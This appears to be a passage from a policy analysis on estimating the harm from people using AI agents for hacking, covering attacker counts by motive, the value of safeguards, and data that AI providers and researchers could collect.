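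For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used AI models simulating experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the models with human experts, the AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the AI estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The number of attackers is one such quantity, so it is among the least reliable parts of the calculation, even before anyone divides it by motive.

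A threat model that leaves out motives and considers only capability still implies a guess about how many people will use that capability, usually that the number will stay the same or doesn't matter. Writing the guess down as a range at least lets other people dispute it.

A wide range is often enough to make a decision. Suppose there could be anywhere from 3,000 to 30,000 thrill-seekers, with the other numbers as before. They would cause yearly losses of between £24 million and £240 million. A safeguard that halves their chance of success would save between £12 million and £120 million. If it costs £5 million, it is worth having at either end of the range. If it costs £30 million, it pays for itself only if there are more than 7,500 thrill-seekers, so a better estimate is worth paying for.

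The objection is much stronger against fine distinctions between motives, because attackers with several motives may not know which mattered most. So threat models should use a few broad groups and rely on behaviour where possible, since a demand for payment is easier to establish than a craving for status. Analysts could also check the categories by having two people sort the same cases independently and seeing how often they agree.

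Better data exists or would be fairly easy to collect for every part of the model.

| Quantity | Data that would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | Repeated anonymous surveys that ask about failed attempts as well as successes | Joke answers and poor memory |
| Attempts | AI providers' counts of refused requests from new and returning users | One person can have several accounts |
| Chance of success | Trials of novices using current agents against networks with active defenders | Volunteers may differ from attackers |
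| Loss per success | Victims' and insurers' records, including the cost of recovery | Small victims often don't report |
| Motive | Police interviews, referral forms and what attackers did with their access | People give flattering reasons |

Researchers can also use forum archives to study motive. The CrimeBB archive covers more than 15 years, so they could compare the reasons newcomers gave before and after AI agents became available.

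AI providers could contribute fastest, because they see requests as people make them. Each quarter, they could publish how many accounts made a serious hacking request for the first time, how many tried again after a refusal and how many mentioned money. These counts alone would narrow the range, and providers wouldn't need to publish anybody's conversations. Outside researchers would need to check how the providers classified the requests.
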